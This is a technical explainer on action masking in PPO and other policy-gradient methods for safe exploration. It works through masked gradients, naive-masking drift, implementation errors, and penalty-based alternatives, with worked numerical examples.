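# Action masking in policy-gradient reinforcement learning: PPO and safe exploration

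## Policy gradients, PPO and the problem of unsafe exploration

Action masking is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. Before each choice, a mask limits which actions the agent can take. The technique became common in game-playing systems, where the rules forbid most of the moves a program could attempt. It can also keep a robot or an industrial controller from taking actions that would do damage, even early in training, when the agent knows nothing. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), an algorithm OpenAI published in 2017, is a common choice for training such agents. With PPO, the agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well, which is dangerous when the actions it tries can do damage.

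### States, actions and the policy

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, describe a robot that has to cross an island to a goal without touching the water. The island is a grid of cells. The robot's *state* is the cell it stands on, and its *actions* are left, right, up and down. Every step brings a *reward* of −1, which discourages dawdling, and reaching the goal brings +50 and ends the episode. Water also ends the episode, because the robot is not waterproof and breaks. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment onwards, so a ten-step walk to the goal returns 50 − 10 = 40. Most algorithms shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1 (0.99 for the agents that Leike and colleagues trained). With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the return from that step is

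$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. It is usually a neural network, and θ stands for all the network's adjustable parameters. The network does not output probabilities directly. It gives each action a raw score, the *logit*, and a function called the softmax turns the scores $l_i$ into probabilities:

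$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions whose logits all equal 1.0, so the softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. Because an exponential is never zero, no finite logit, however low, rules out an unsafe action. A robot that has learnt to give the fatal step a probability of 0.1 per cent will still take it about once in every thousand visits to the water's edge.

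### The policy gradient

Policy gradient methods change θ in whatever direction raises the expected return, $J$. The standard formula for that direction, over an episode of $T$ steps, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

The algorithm runs the policy for many episodes. For each action taken, it finds the parameter change that would make that action more probable in that state, and scales the change by the return that followed. It then averages the results over the episodes. A high return pushes an action's probability up strongly, and a negative return pushes it down.

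If the agent in the four-logit case samples the first action and earns a return of 1, the gradient with respect to the logits is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. A gradient step of size 1 raises the first action's probability from 0.25 to about 0.48 and lowers the others to about 0.17 each. Probabilities must sum to one, so changing one action's probability always changes the others too.

In Huang and Ontañón's example, every action earns a reward of +1, so none is better than any other, yet the update still favours whichever action was sampled. These updates cancel out over many samples, but until then they add noise. The usual remedy is to scale each update by the *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. To estimate that average, the algorithm trains a *value network*, or *critic*, to predict the return $V(s)$ from each state. With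 an accurate critic, every advantage in the example is zero and the policy correctly stays the same.

The simplest estimate of the advantage compares the critic's predictions before and after a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Say the critic values the robot's present cell at 38, and ignore discounting. A step towards the goal costs 1 and leads to a cell worth 40, which gives −1 + 40 − 38 = +1. A step into the water costs 1 and leads nowhere, since the episode is over, which gives −1 + 0 − 38 = −39. That is a loud signal, and the update will make the step much rarer. But the algorithm has the number only because the robot went into the water. (In practice PPO usually blends such differences over many later steps, a method called generalised advantage estimation. The dependence on having tried the action stays the same.)

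### What PPO adds

The plain formula wastes data. It assumes that the experience came from the current policy, so after one update the batch is stale. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to reuse each batch for several updates, which with the plain formula often leads to what they call "destructively large policy updates". Their answer starts from the *probability ratio*

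$$\rho_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy as the updates have left it so far. The ratio begins at 1 and drifts as the updates accumulate. PPO maximises a *clipped objective*, in which $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and ε is a small number, typically 0.2:

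$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.25 when the agent chose it. If its advantage was positive, the objective improves as the probability rises to 0.30, and then stops improving. If its advantage was negative, the objective improves until the probability has fallen to 0.20. The minimum in the formula makes the rule one-sided. If updates for other samples have lowered the probability of an action with a positive advantage to 0.15, the unclipped term applies and the gradient raises it again. Clipping removes the incentive to go past these limits but doesn't guarantee that the probability stays within them, because all states share the same parameters and an update meant for one state can also change the probabilities in another.

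Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy, though the average was negative only because of one task, a running robot called half cheetah. The best variant that penalised policy changes instead of clipping them scored 0.74.

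Two further terms complete the objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[L_t^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

The squared error trains the critic to predict the returns in the batch, $V_t^{\text{targ}}$. The last term is an *entropy bonus*. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, and a small bonus for it keeps the policy from settling too early on the first thing that worked. The designer sets the weights $c_1$ and $c_2$. In each round of training, several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then computes the advantages, makes several passes over the batch in small portions, discards the batch and repeats the process with the updated policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the same clipped objective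 and learned critic as the standard form, now for training language models.

PPO limits the size of policy updates to protect training from collapse. In its objective, only the reward distinguishes a step into the water from a step onto dry land. PPO also has no separate exploration mechanism, so the agent explores by sampling actions at random from its policy. The entropy bonus encourages the agent to keep some probability on every action, including the fatal step into the water.

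### Why trial and error is a safety problem

Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy gradient method closely related to PPO, and Rainbow, which learns the value of each action instead, on the island for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but each went into the water more than 100 times while learning. The environment supplied the distance to the nearest water at every step, but this had no effect because neither algorithm was built to use it as a constraint.

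Breaking a robot in a simulator does no real damage, but outside one, a badly chosen action can destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out a research agenda for the field, contrasts video games, where a bad experiment loses some points, with robot helicopters that may fly into the ground. Common exploration rules pick actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, and neither accounts for danger. More sophisticated exploration could be even worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more harm than one that acts at random.

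Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, trace this problem to the theory behind most exploration methods, which assumes that the environment is *ergodic*. In an ergodic environment, any state can be reached from any other under some policy, so the agent can eventually recover from every mistake. A helicopter cannot recover from a crash, and they point out that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored them to any reasonable degree.

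Most developers train in simulation, which removes much of the danger. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected developers to move training into the real world because simulators model things like human behaviour poorly. Failures can also impair learning. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), which still uses the island as a test, agents without information about safety became reluctant to explore and settled on a poor policy.

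The term *safe exploration* goes back at least to *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, who worked at Siemens and had industrial plants in mind. They call a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a set threshold, and a state *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. Their test case is a simplified gas turbine. More fuel earns more reward, but once the fuel setting passes 0.5, a humming in the combustion chamber grows at every step and eventually damages the machine. By their formulas, a step that brings the turbine to a fuel setting of 0.95 and a humming level of 4.7 earns a reward of about 2.8, more than twice the 1.166 that the optimal policy averages. A safety check that looked only one step ahead would allow this step, but the resulting state is supercritical. Even if the controller then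 cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the reward drops to about 0.5 on the next step and about −5 on the one after, far below the fatal threshold of −1.

Later definitions of safe exploration differ somewhat. Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to be able to return to its starting state with a chosen probability. Leike and colleagues require it to satisfy a constraint at all times, including during learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes safe exploration more loosely as minimising harm that arises from the learning process. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the wider term *safe reinforcement learning*, which also covers the behaviour of the finished system.

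The constraint version suits masking best, since a mask allows or forbids particular actions in particular states. Moldovan and Abbeel object to defining safety this way. In one of their counterexamples, a safe policy and an unsafe policy use the same action in the same state but differ in how often they use it. An action with a small chance of disaster may be acceptable once but reckless a thousand times, and a mask that allows it will allow it every time. The objection does not apply if the mask allows only actions that are certain to leave a safe way to continue. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hold methods to roughly this standard, and meeting it requires a trustworthy model of the system.

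### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

Most research on masking has little to do with danger. Huang and Ontañón study strategy games, where the agent chooses from the same fixed list of actions in every situation. For the game Dota 2 the list has 1,837,080 entries, and at any moment most of them are *invalid actions*, which the rules make impossible or useless in the current state. Examples are walking into a wall and buying an item without enough gold. On the island, a move into a wall is invalid because the robot stays where it is and loses a step. A move into the water is an *unsafe action*, which the robot can carry out but which causes harm.

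Some authors group impossible and unsafe actions together. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) count an action as valid only if it is both possible and safe, and give walking into lava as an example of an unsafe action. Their theorem about training without a mask assumes that in every state the agent visits, each invalid action has a lower expected return than some valid one. This assumption is obviously right for opening a door that isn't there, but it can fail for unsafe actions.

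In another of the gridworlds, a box stands between the robot and the goal, and the short route pushes the box into a spot from which the robot cannot move it back. The reward depends only on the number of steps and reaching the goal, so the short route earns the most, and both A2C and Rainbow learned policies that took no account of what happened to the box. Without intervention, the policy gradient makes useless actions rarer because their advantage is negative, but it makes an unsafe action more common when that action earns enough reward to have a positive advantage.

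Invalid and unsafe actions also differ in their consequences. An agent in a game can attempt thousands of invalid moves and lose only time, so researchers can freely compare training with and without a mask. On a real turbine, a single unsafe action may damage the machine. A game engine can also list the legal moves exactly, but someone has to predict which actions are unsafe, using a model that may be wrong. Evidence from games is therefore a good guide to how masks affect the speed of learning, but a weaker guide to what happens when a safety mask is missing or mistaken.

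Designers mostly use one of three approaches to keep a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so the policy samples only from the *safe action set*, the actions that a safety check allows in the current state. *Penalties* leave every action available but give unsafe ones a negative reward, so the policy learns to avoid them. *Correction* lets the policy choose any action. If the choice fails the safety check, the method substitutes a safe action (*action replacement*) or moves the choice to the nearest safe one (*action projection*) before the agent acts.

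## The case for masking: rule out unsafe actions before the policy chooses

Plain PPO learns that water is dangerous only from the times the robot walks into it. The main argument for masking is that a safety check outside the network can rule out those moves in advance. If the check is correct, the robot stays out of the water from the first step of training, and the reward doesn't have to account for drowning. PPO still learns properly with a mask, provided that the program applies the same mask when it samples an action and when it later learns from that action, a condition programmers can easily break by accident.

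Action masking comes from strategy games, where it was not used for safety. The paper *StarCraft II* (2017) limits its agents to the kinds of action currently available, as the game's interface does for human players. It removes the unavailable ones and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. OpenAI's Dota 2 system also used masks. Huang and Ontañón found that such papers usually gave masking a few sentences and no justification. Yet *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which trains agents on a smaller strategy game, calls masking the most important augmentation in its experiments.

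### Masked PPO step by step

The following example shows one round of masked PPO. The island robot has water directly above it, and its actions are listed in the order left, right, up, down.

1. Before the robot moves, the safety check computes the mask for its present cell, [1, 1, 0, 1], where 0 marks a forbidden action.
2. The network computes its four logits as usual. The program replaces the forbidden one with a large negative number $M$, typically −100,000,000.
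3. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The forbidden action's share is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the three allowed actions divide the whole between them.
4. The program samples an action from these masked probabilities, and the robot carries it out.
5. The program stores what PPO always stores (the state, the action, the reward, the critic's prediction and the log-probability of the action) and adds the mask.
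6. When the batch is full, the program computes the advantages. The mask plays no part in this calculation, because the critic predicts a return from the state alone.
7. In every pass over the batch, the network computes fresh logits for each stored state. The program applies the stored mask to them and uses the resulting probabilities for the ratio and the entropy bonus. It also uses them for the *KL divergence*, if it tracks that. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones.

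With $m(a,s)$ equal to 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked policy and its ratio are

$$\pi'_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{m(a,s)\, e^{l_a}}{\sum_b m(b,s)\, e^{l_b}}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi'_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi'_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Storing the mask takes little memory and avoids rerunning the safety check in each pass. It also guarantees that the update uses the mask that applied when the robot acted, even if the check has changed since.

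Developers rarely have to write this themselves. SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO* documents a ready-made version for Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of reinforcement learning algorithms. This version handles actions chosen from one list, from several lists at once or from on/off switches. It does not support continuous actions, such as a steering angle, or policies with memory. The code, in SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.ppo_mask.ppo_mask*, follows the steps above. It fetches the mask before each move, stops with an error if the environment cannot supply one, and by default makes ten passes over the batch with the stored masks.

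The mask also changes what the critic learns. If the robot's three safe moves from its cell lead to returns averaging 38, the cell is worth 38 under the mask. An untrained agent without a mask steps into the water a quarter of the time, for a return of −1, so the cell is worth only 0.75 × 38 − 0.25 × 1 = 28.25. Its critic learns lower values for every cell near the shore because the agent sometimes steps into the water at random, and the policy then learns to stay inland even where the shore is the shortest route.

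### The four-action example

Huang and Ontañón return to their four equal logits, for which the unmasked gradient was [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25], and forbid the third action, which on the island is the step up into the water. The logits become [1, 1, −100,000,000, 1] and the probabilities [0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33]. If the robot goes left and earns a return of 1, the gradient with respect to the logits is

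$$\nabla_l \log \pi'(\text{left}) = [0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33]$$

A gradient step of size 1 raises the masked probability of going left from 0.33 to about 0.58 and lowers the other two allowed moves to about 0.21 each. (PPO's clipping would remove the incentive once the probability passed 0.40, which is 1.2 times a third.)

The zero in the third place matters most for learning. The program has replaced the network's logit for "up" with a constant, so changing that logit can't affect the result, and the update leaves the logit at 1.0. The agent learns nothing in this state about stepping into the water, although in a real network, updates for other states can still change that logit through shared weights.

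### Why the masked gradient is a true policy gradient

The policy gradient formula requires log-probabilities from the policy that chose the actions. With a mask, the network only partly determines the choice, so it isn't obvious that the formula still holds. Huang and Ontañón prove that it does. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with the constant $M$. Both operations are differentiable, with slopes of 1 and 0 respectively, and so is the softmax. The masked probability $\pi'_\theta(a \mid s)$ is therefore a differentiable function of the network's parameters θ, as the policy gradient theorem requires, and the gradient computed from $\log \pi'_\theta$ is the policy gradient of the masked policy.

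The argument still holds if the mask changes abruptly between neighbouring cells, because the derivative is with respect to θ while the state stays fixed. But the mask must depend only on the state. If it also depended on the network being trained, for example by forbidding any action to which the critic assigned a low value, a small change in θ could switch an action on or off, and the gradient would omit the effect of that jump.

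The result looks less surprising if we ignore the mask and assume that different actions are available in different cells. Only three are available below the water, so the policy there is an ordinary softmax over three logits, and the network's fourth output is unused.

The proposition establishes the direction of an update, not how quickly the agent learns. Gradient ascent can settle on a mediocre policy with or without a mask, and if the mask forbids a move that the best route needs, even the best masked policy will be worse than the best unmasked one. The proof doesn't depend on the mask being safe, so a mask that forbade dry land and allowed the water would give an equally valid gradient. The proof also doesn't cover what the network would do with the mask switched off, because training maximises the return of the masked policy. Strictly, the proof applies to PPO only at the start of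 each round, when every ratio is 1 and the clipped objective has the same gradient as the plain formula. After that, PPO follows its usual approximation, computed on masked probabilities.

### What naive masking leaves out

*Naive masking* samples actions from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the unmasked ones. This shortcut is natural because the mask seems no longer needed once the robot has acted, and *Gym-μRTS* cites earlier work that used it.

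Let $Z$ be the total unmasked probability of the allowed actions, which is 0.75 in the example. Masking divides each allowed action's probability by $Z$, so for any allowed action

$$\log \pi'_\theta(a \mid s) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log Z_\theta(s), \qquad Z_\theta(s) = \sum_{b\ \text{allowed}} \pi_\theta(b \mid s)$$

Naive masking keeps $\log \pi_\theta$ and drops $\log Z_\theta$. The dropped term looks harmless because it is the same for every allowed action, but $Z$ depends on the network and so has a gradient of its own. With respect to the logits, that gradient is the masked probabilities minus the unmasked ones:

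$$\nabla_l \log Z = \pi' - \pi = [0.083,\ 0.083,\ -0.25,\ 0.083]$$

Subtracting this from the unmasked gradient [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] gives back the correct [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33].

Suppose every action earns a return of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The correct updates for left, right and down are [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33], [−0.33, 0.67, 0, −0.33] and [−0.33, −0.33, 0, 0.67], which average to zero. The naive updates put 0.75 on the chosen action and −0.25 on each of the others, so they average to [0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083]. The robot never chooses "up", so no sample contributes the 0.75 that would offset the −0.25s.

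In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) analyse the general case in which one set of probabilities generates the data and another is used to compute the gradient. They split the average update into a *signal* that reflects which actions earned more and a *drift* that depends on the rewards only through their mean. For naive masking with a mean return of $c$, the drift is $c\,(\pi' - \pi)$.

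Its direction depends on the sign of $c$. With $c = 1$, one average step of size 1 lowers the unmasked probability of "up" from 0.25 to 0.19. With $c = -1$, the same step raises it to 0.32, and the next step is larger because the change in a forbidden action's logit is proportional to that action's probability. On the island, every move has a reward of $-1$, so a robot that has not yet found the goal has only negative returns. Naive masking on those raw returns would steadily increase the network's unmasked probability of moving into the water, even though the robot has never tried it. With positive returns, that probability would fall, as a safety engineer would want, but only because of how the designer happened to scale the rewards.

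The drift also distorts the choice among allowed actions. Suppose the unmasked probabilities are 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third action is forbidden. A constant return of 1 adds 0.15 to the first action's logit on average, but only 0.025 to the logits of the other two allowed actions. The first action's masked probability rises from 0.75 to about 0.77, even though all the actions are equally good. Over thousands of updates, this strengthens whatever preference the policy happened to start with.

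An accurate critic removes most of the error. In PPO, $c$ is the mean advantage in that state, which is zero with an exact critic, so the naive and correct gradients agree on average. Marek and Ryabinin make the same point about exact value functions. The error is therefore largest early in training, when the critic is still poor and the untrained network gives forbidden actions most of its probability. Many implementations, including SB3-Contrib's, also subtract the batch's mean advantage, which makes the average zero over the batch but can leave it positive in some states and negative in others. This is consistent with Huang and Ontañón's finding that naive masking could still train working agents, but with a far higher KL divergence between successive policies than any other method they tried.

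### When the ratio mixes masked and unmasked probabilities

A program can also store the masked log-probability when it samples an action, then omit the mask in the update. The ratio then has an unmasked probability in the numerator and a masked one in the denominator. In the four-action example, it starts at 0.25/0.33 = 0.75, which is below PPO's usual lower clipping limit of 0.8 before the network has changed.

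Because the ratio is already below the lower limit, actions with a negative advantage get no gradient, and the agent learns only from actions with a positive advantage in that state. It also learns too much from them, since the ratio reaches the upper limit of 1.2 only when the unmasked probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.40, an increase of 60 per cent instead of the intended 20 per cent.

The opposite mistake is to apply the mask during the update but not when computing the stored probability. The ratio then starts at 0.33/0.25 = 1.33, and the agent learns only from actions that turned out worse than expected.

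| New probability | Old probability | Starting ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Masked | 1 | Correct gradient | Correct gradient |
| Unmasked | Unmasked (naive masking) | 1 | Gradient with drift | Gradient with drift |
| Unmasked | Masked | 0.75 | Gradient with drift | No gradient |
| Masked | Unmasked | 1.33 | No gradient | Gradient, scaled up by a third |

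When the update omits the mask, the ratio starts at $Z$, so the fault appears in any state where the policy gives forbidden actions more than 20 per cent of its probability. In large action spaces, that includes nearly every state early in training. On Huang and Ontañón's largest map, the agent chooses which unit to command from 576 cells, of which usually only two are valid, so an untrained network would start with a ratio of about 0.0035.

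The mixed ratio can even halt training. SB3-Contrib estimates the KL divergence as the average of $(\rho - 1) - \log \rho$ and, if the user has set a target, stops updating once the estimate exceeds 1.5 times that target. A ratio of 0.75 gives an estimate of 0.038 even though the policy hasn't changed. If the target were 0.02 and every state resembled the example, the estimate would exceed the threshold of 0.03, and the program would stop before its first update in every round.

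Programmers may write the mixed ratio deliberately because it resembles *importance sampling*, a standard correction that lets one policy learn from another's data by weighting each sample by the ratio of their probabilities. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that this correction cannot remove the drift when the sampler excludes some actions entirely. The weight is $Z$ for every allowed action, so it shrinks the drift by a factor of $Z$ without changing its direction. No other weighting of the sampled actions removes the drift either, because the updates needed to cancel it would have to come from actions that the agent never takes.

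According to a comment in the SB3-Contrib code, the ratio of new to old action probabilities "should be one at the first iteration", which gives a simple test for masking errors. Any other value in the first minibatch of the first epoch suggests that the mask is missing from one of the two probabilities. Naive masking passes this test because it omits the mask from both. Setting every advantage to 1 and averaging the gradient over many samples will catch naive masking, since the average should be close to zero when the mask is applied correctly.

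### The same mismatch in language models

Naive masking also occurs in reinforcement learning for language models. Each action is a *token* (a word or part of a word), and the sampler often keeps only the most likely tokens, for example the smallest set that holds 95 per cent of the probability (*top-p* sampling). This is a mask, though the policy's own probabilities determine it and its purpose is quality, not safety. If the training program then computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, it omits the same $\log Z$ term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open model, describes a remedy called "Keep Sampling Mask", which saves each mask during sampling and applies it to the current policy during training. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already built a top-p mask into the policy, using a periodically updated copy of the network.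 Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the update omits the mask, using a model with two billion parameters and a set of mathematics problems. Long answers failed more often than short ones, which made the average advantage per token slightly negative, so the drift pushed probability towards the excluded tokens. Accuracy on unseen problems fell from about 46 per cent to zero within 50 steps. When the update used probabilities rescaled over the kept tokens, accuracy reached 69 per cent after 100 steps. Importance ratios left 98 per cent of the drift in place. Developers can also avoid the mismatch by sampling from the full vocabulary, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) does in its experiments.

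### Entropy under a mask

Four equally likely actions have an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39. Forbidding one of them lowers the maximum entropy to ln 3, about 1.10. If the program computes the entropy bonus from the masked probabilities, the bonus spreads the policy over the three safe moves and does not change the forbidden logit. If it uses the unmasked probabilities, the bonus pushes the probabilities of all four moves towards 0.25, including the step into the water. The robot never takes that step, so it has no bad experience that would lower the step's unmasked probability.

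Masking makes entropy harder to interpret as a sign of progress. When only two of the 576 cells are valid, masking lowers the maximum entropy from 6.36 to 0.69. A falling average may mean that the policy is concentrating on fewer of the valid actions, or only that the agent now spends more time in states with few safe actions. Where the mask leaves a single action, its masked probability is 1 whatever the logits are, so the entropy is zero and the ratio stays at 1. The policy gradient from that step is also zero, though the critic can still learn from it. An agent under a very strict mask may therefore collect a large batch with little data that can improve its policy.

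### Errors in applying the mask

Some masking mistakes still allow forbidden actions. For example, if $M$ is −10 and the three allowed logits are 1, the forbidden action keeps a probability of about 0.0000056. Nobody would notice this in a game, but over a million such choices the robot would walk into the water about five or six times.

An empty safe action set is more dangerous. When every action is forbidden, the program replaces every logit with the same $M$, and the softmax of four equal numbers is 0.25 each. The agent then picks a forbidden action at random, with no error message. Some formulations use negative infinity instead, among them *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025). The softmax then has to divide zero by zero, which usually crashes the program or fills it with invalid numbers. For a safety mask a crash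 in simulation is the better outcome, because it exposes the gap, but a real machine needs a designated fallback action for such states. (Negative infinity has a drawback of its own. The entropy formula multiplies each probability by its logarithm, and zero times negative infinity is undefined, so the code has to treat forbidden actions separately.)

Applying the mask at the wrong point can distort the policy's choice among allowed actions. Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025), in *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines*, train PPO to assign tasks to workstations. They describe a network that outputs probabilities, a mask that sets the infeasible ones to negative infinity, and a softmax that rescales the rest. Taken literally, this runs the allowed actions through a softmax twice. The second softmax's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no allowed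 action can end up more than $e$, about 2.7, times as likely as another. With three allowed actions, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.57, 0.22 and 0.22. With a hundred, no action's probability could exceed 2.7 per cent. Forbidden actions still have zero probability, so a check for violations would miss the problem. Their masked agent learned an optimal schedule, so the description may be loose and the code may mask the logits as usual.

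Masking takes more care when an action has several parts. In the game Huang and Ontañón used, a command combines eight choices, such as which unit acts and in which direction it moves. On a 10-by-10 map, this gives about 92 million combinations. Their network treats the eight choices as independent, so it needs only 236 logits, and each choice can have its own mask. They masked only two of the eight, so some invalid commands were still possible, though a game engine can ignore these.

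Separate masks cannot express a rule about combinations. Suppose a robot chooses a direction and a speed, and may approach the water slowly but not fast. A mask on each choice must either forbid high speed in every direction or allow the dangerous pair. A mask over whole combinations would solve this but would bring back the long list of combinations. Alternatively, the policy can choose the parts in sequence, each depending on the ones before, as in *StarCraft II*. The program can then compute the speed mask after the robot has picked a direction. Ali and colleagues use a similar idea to resolve conflicts between workstations. The program takes the stations in random order, enters each one's choice into a simulated copy of the factory, and computes the next mask from that copy, so that two stations cannot claim the same task. For PPO, the program has to store all the masks in such a sequence,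 because the speed mask for "up" is wrong for "left".

The mask stored with each action must also be the one that applied when the action was chosen. If a program fetches the mask after the move instead of before, it stores the next cell's mask with the current action. When that mask forbids the recorded action, the action's new probability is zero, and so is the ratio. The policy gradient for that sample is then zero whether the advantage is positive or negative, so the agent silently loses part of its data.

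Even if a mask is applied during training, other parts of the software may run without it. SB3-Contrib's documentation tells users to replace the library's standard evaluation routines with versions that handle masks, and says masks are optional after training. The library's tool for debugging a new environment takes a random action and ignores the mask. This is harmless in a simulator, but if the environment is connected to a real machine, the tool can carry out an action that the mask is meant to prevent.

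## The case for penalties: let the policy learn what is unsafe

A mask can forbid only what somebody knows how to check in advance, and often nobody does. The builder of a walking robot can detect a fall but may have no formula for which joint movements will lead to one. With penalties, the designer only has to detect harm and subtract something from the reward when it occurs, and PPO learns which actions led to it. Krasowski and colleagues see the main advantage of such methods as letting the agent learn about safety from experience, without an explicit model of the robot or its surroundings. They think the methods are promising where unsafe actions cause no major damage.

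Penalties can also express degrees of risk. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, penalizes a robot more the deeper it goes into certain hazards. Adding up the penalties over an episode also accounts for repetition, which answers Moldovan and Abbeel's objection to judging actions one at a time. Penalties also let the agent accept a small risk when the gain is large enough.

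Penalties teach the policy itself to avoid unsafe actions. A penalty lowers the logit of an unsafe action, which a mask leaves unchanged, and the network may generalize this to similar states it has never visited. The trained policy can then run without a safety checker, but this generalization is not guaranteed. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that a policy trained with penalties may still violate its constraints, especially in situations unlike those in training. Krasowski and colleagues add that a hand-written penalty can overlook a detail and leave some unsafe behaviour rewarding, and that an agent may learn to act safely while ignoring its task.

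### What a penalty does to the gradient

Take the four equally likely actions again, and suppose that they all earn nothing except the third, which brings a penalty $p$. An average gradient step of size 1 changes the logits by

$$[0.0625p,\ 0.0625p,\ -0.1875p,\ 0.0625p]$$

The agent picks the unsafe third action a quarter of the time, and each such sample moves that action's logit by −0.75p and the others by +0.25p. Averaged over samples, one step lowers the action's probability from 0.25 to about 0.21 with $p = 1$, and to about 0.03 with $p = 10$. To get this result, the designer needed to know only that harm had occurred.

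For an unsafe action with probability $\pi$, the average change in its logit is $-p\,\pi(1-\pi)$. As the action becomes rare, this change shrinks roughly in proportion to its probability, because the agent is seldom penalised for an action it seldom takes. At a probability of 0.001 the change is about 190 times smaller than at 0.25. With $p = 1$, lowering the probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes about 680 average steps, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent takes another 6,750. Many PPO programs also normalise the advantages in a batch by dividing them by their standard deviation. In this simple example, the change then shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the probability.

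If the unsafe action is available in every state, a policy that gives it a probability of 0.001 will take it about 1,000 times in a million steps, and PPO often trains for many millions of steps.

The entropy bonus counteracts the penalty. If the bonus has weight $c$, the best policy in this example gives the unsafe action $e^{-p/c}$ times the probability of a safe one. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) covers the general case. A large enough penalty gives the same solutions as a hard constraint if there is no entropy term, but only a nearly safe policy if there is one.

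### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that running a machine faster earns an extra reward of 1 each time but damages the machine one time in a hundred. With a penalty of $p$ per accident, running faster changes the average reward by $1 - 0.01p$, so it raises the average reward only if $p$ is below 100.

If an accident costs 100 times what the faster setting earns, a penalty of 100 is correct. The designer doesn't need to know the accident rate, because the agent learns it. Penalties work best in this situation. They work less well when the designer wants accidents to be rare regardless of their cost, because the penalty then depends on the accident rate. If the machine breaks one time in a thousand, for example, $p$ has to exceed 1,000.

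Rare accidents are also hard to learn from. An agent that chooses the faster setting 20 times in a batch of 2,048 steps has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no accident. In those batches the data show only the setting's benefit, so PPO makes it more common. Suppose a later batch contains one accident with an advantage of −100, while the other 2,047 advantages are near plus or minus 1. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 2.4, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary advantages to about 0.4 and the accident's to about −41. The agent then learns less than half as much from the rest of the batch as it otherwise would. One accident is also not enough to make the agent avoid the setting, because PPO's clipping removes the incentive to lower the action's probability in that state by more than a fifth per round.

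A small change in a fixed penalty can also reverse the best policy. At $p = 99$ the best policy always takes the faster setting, and at $p = 101$ it never does. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar effect in a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", trained to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1 the robot ran up very high safety costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learnt to earn any reward.

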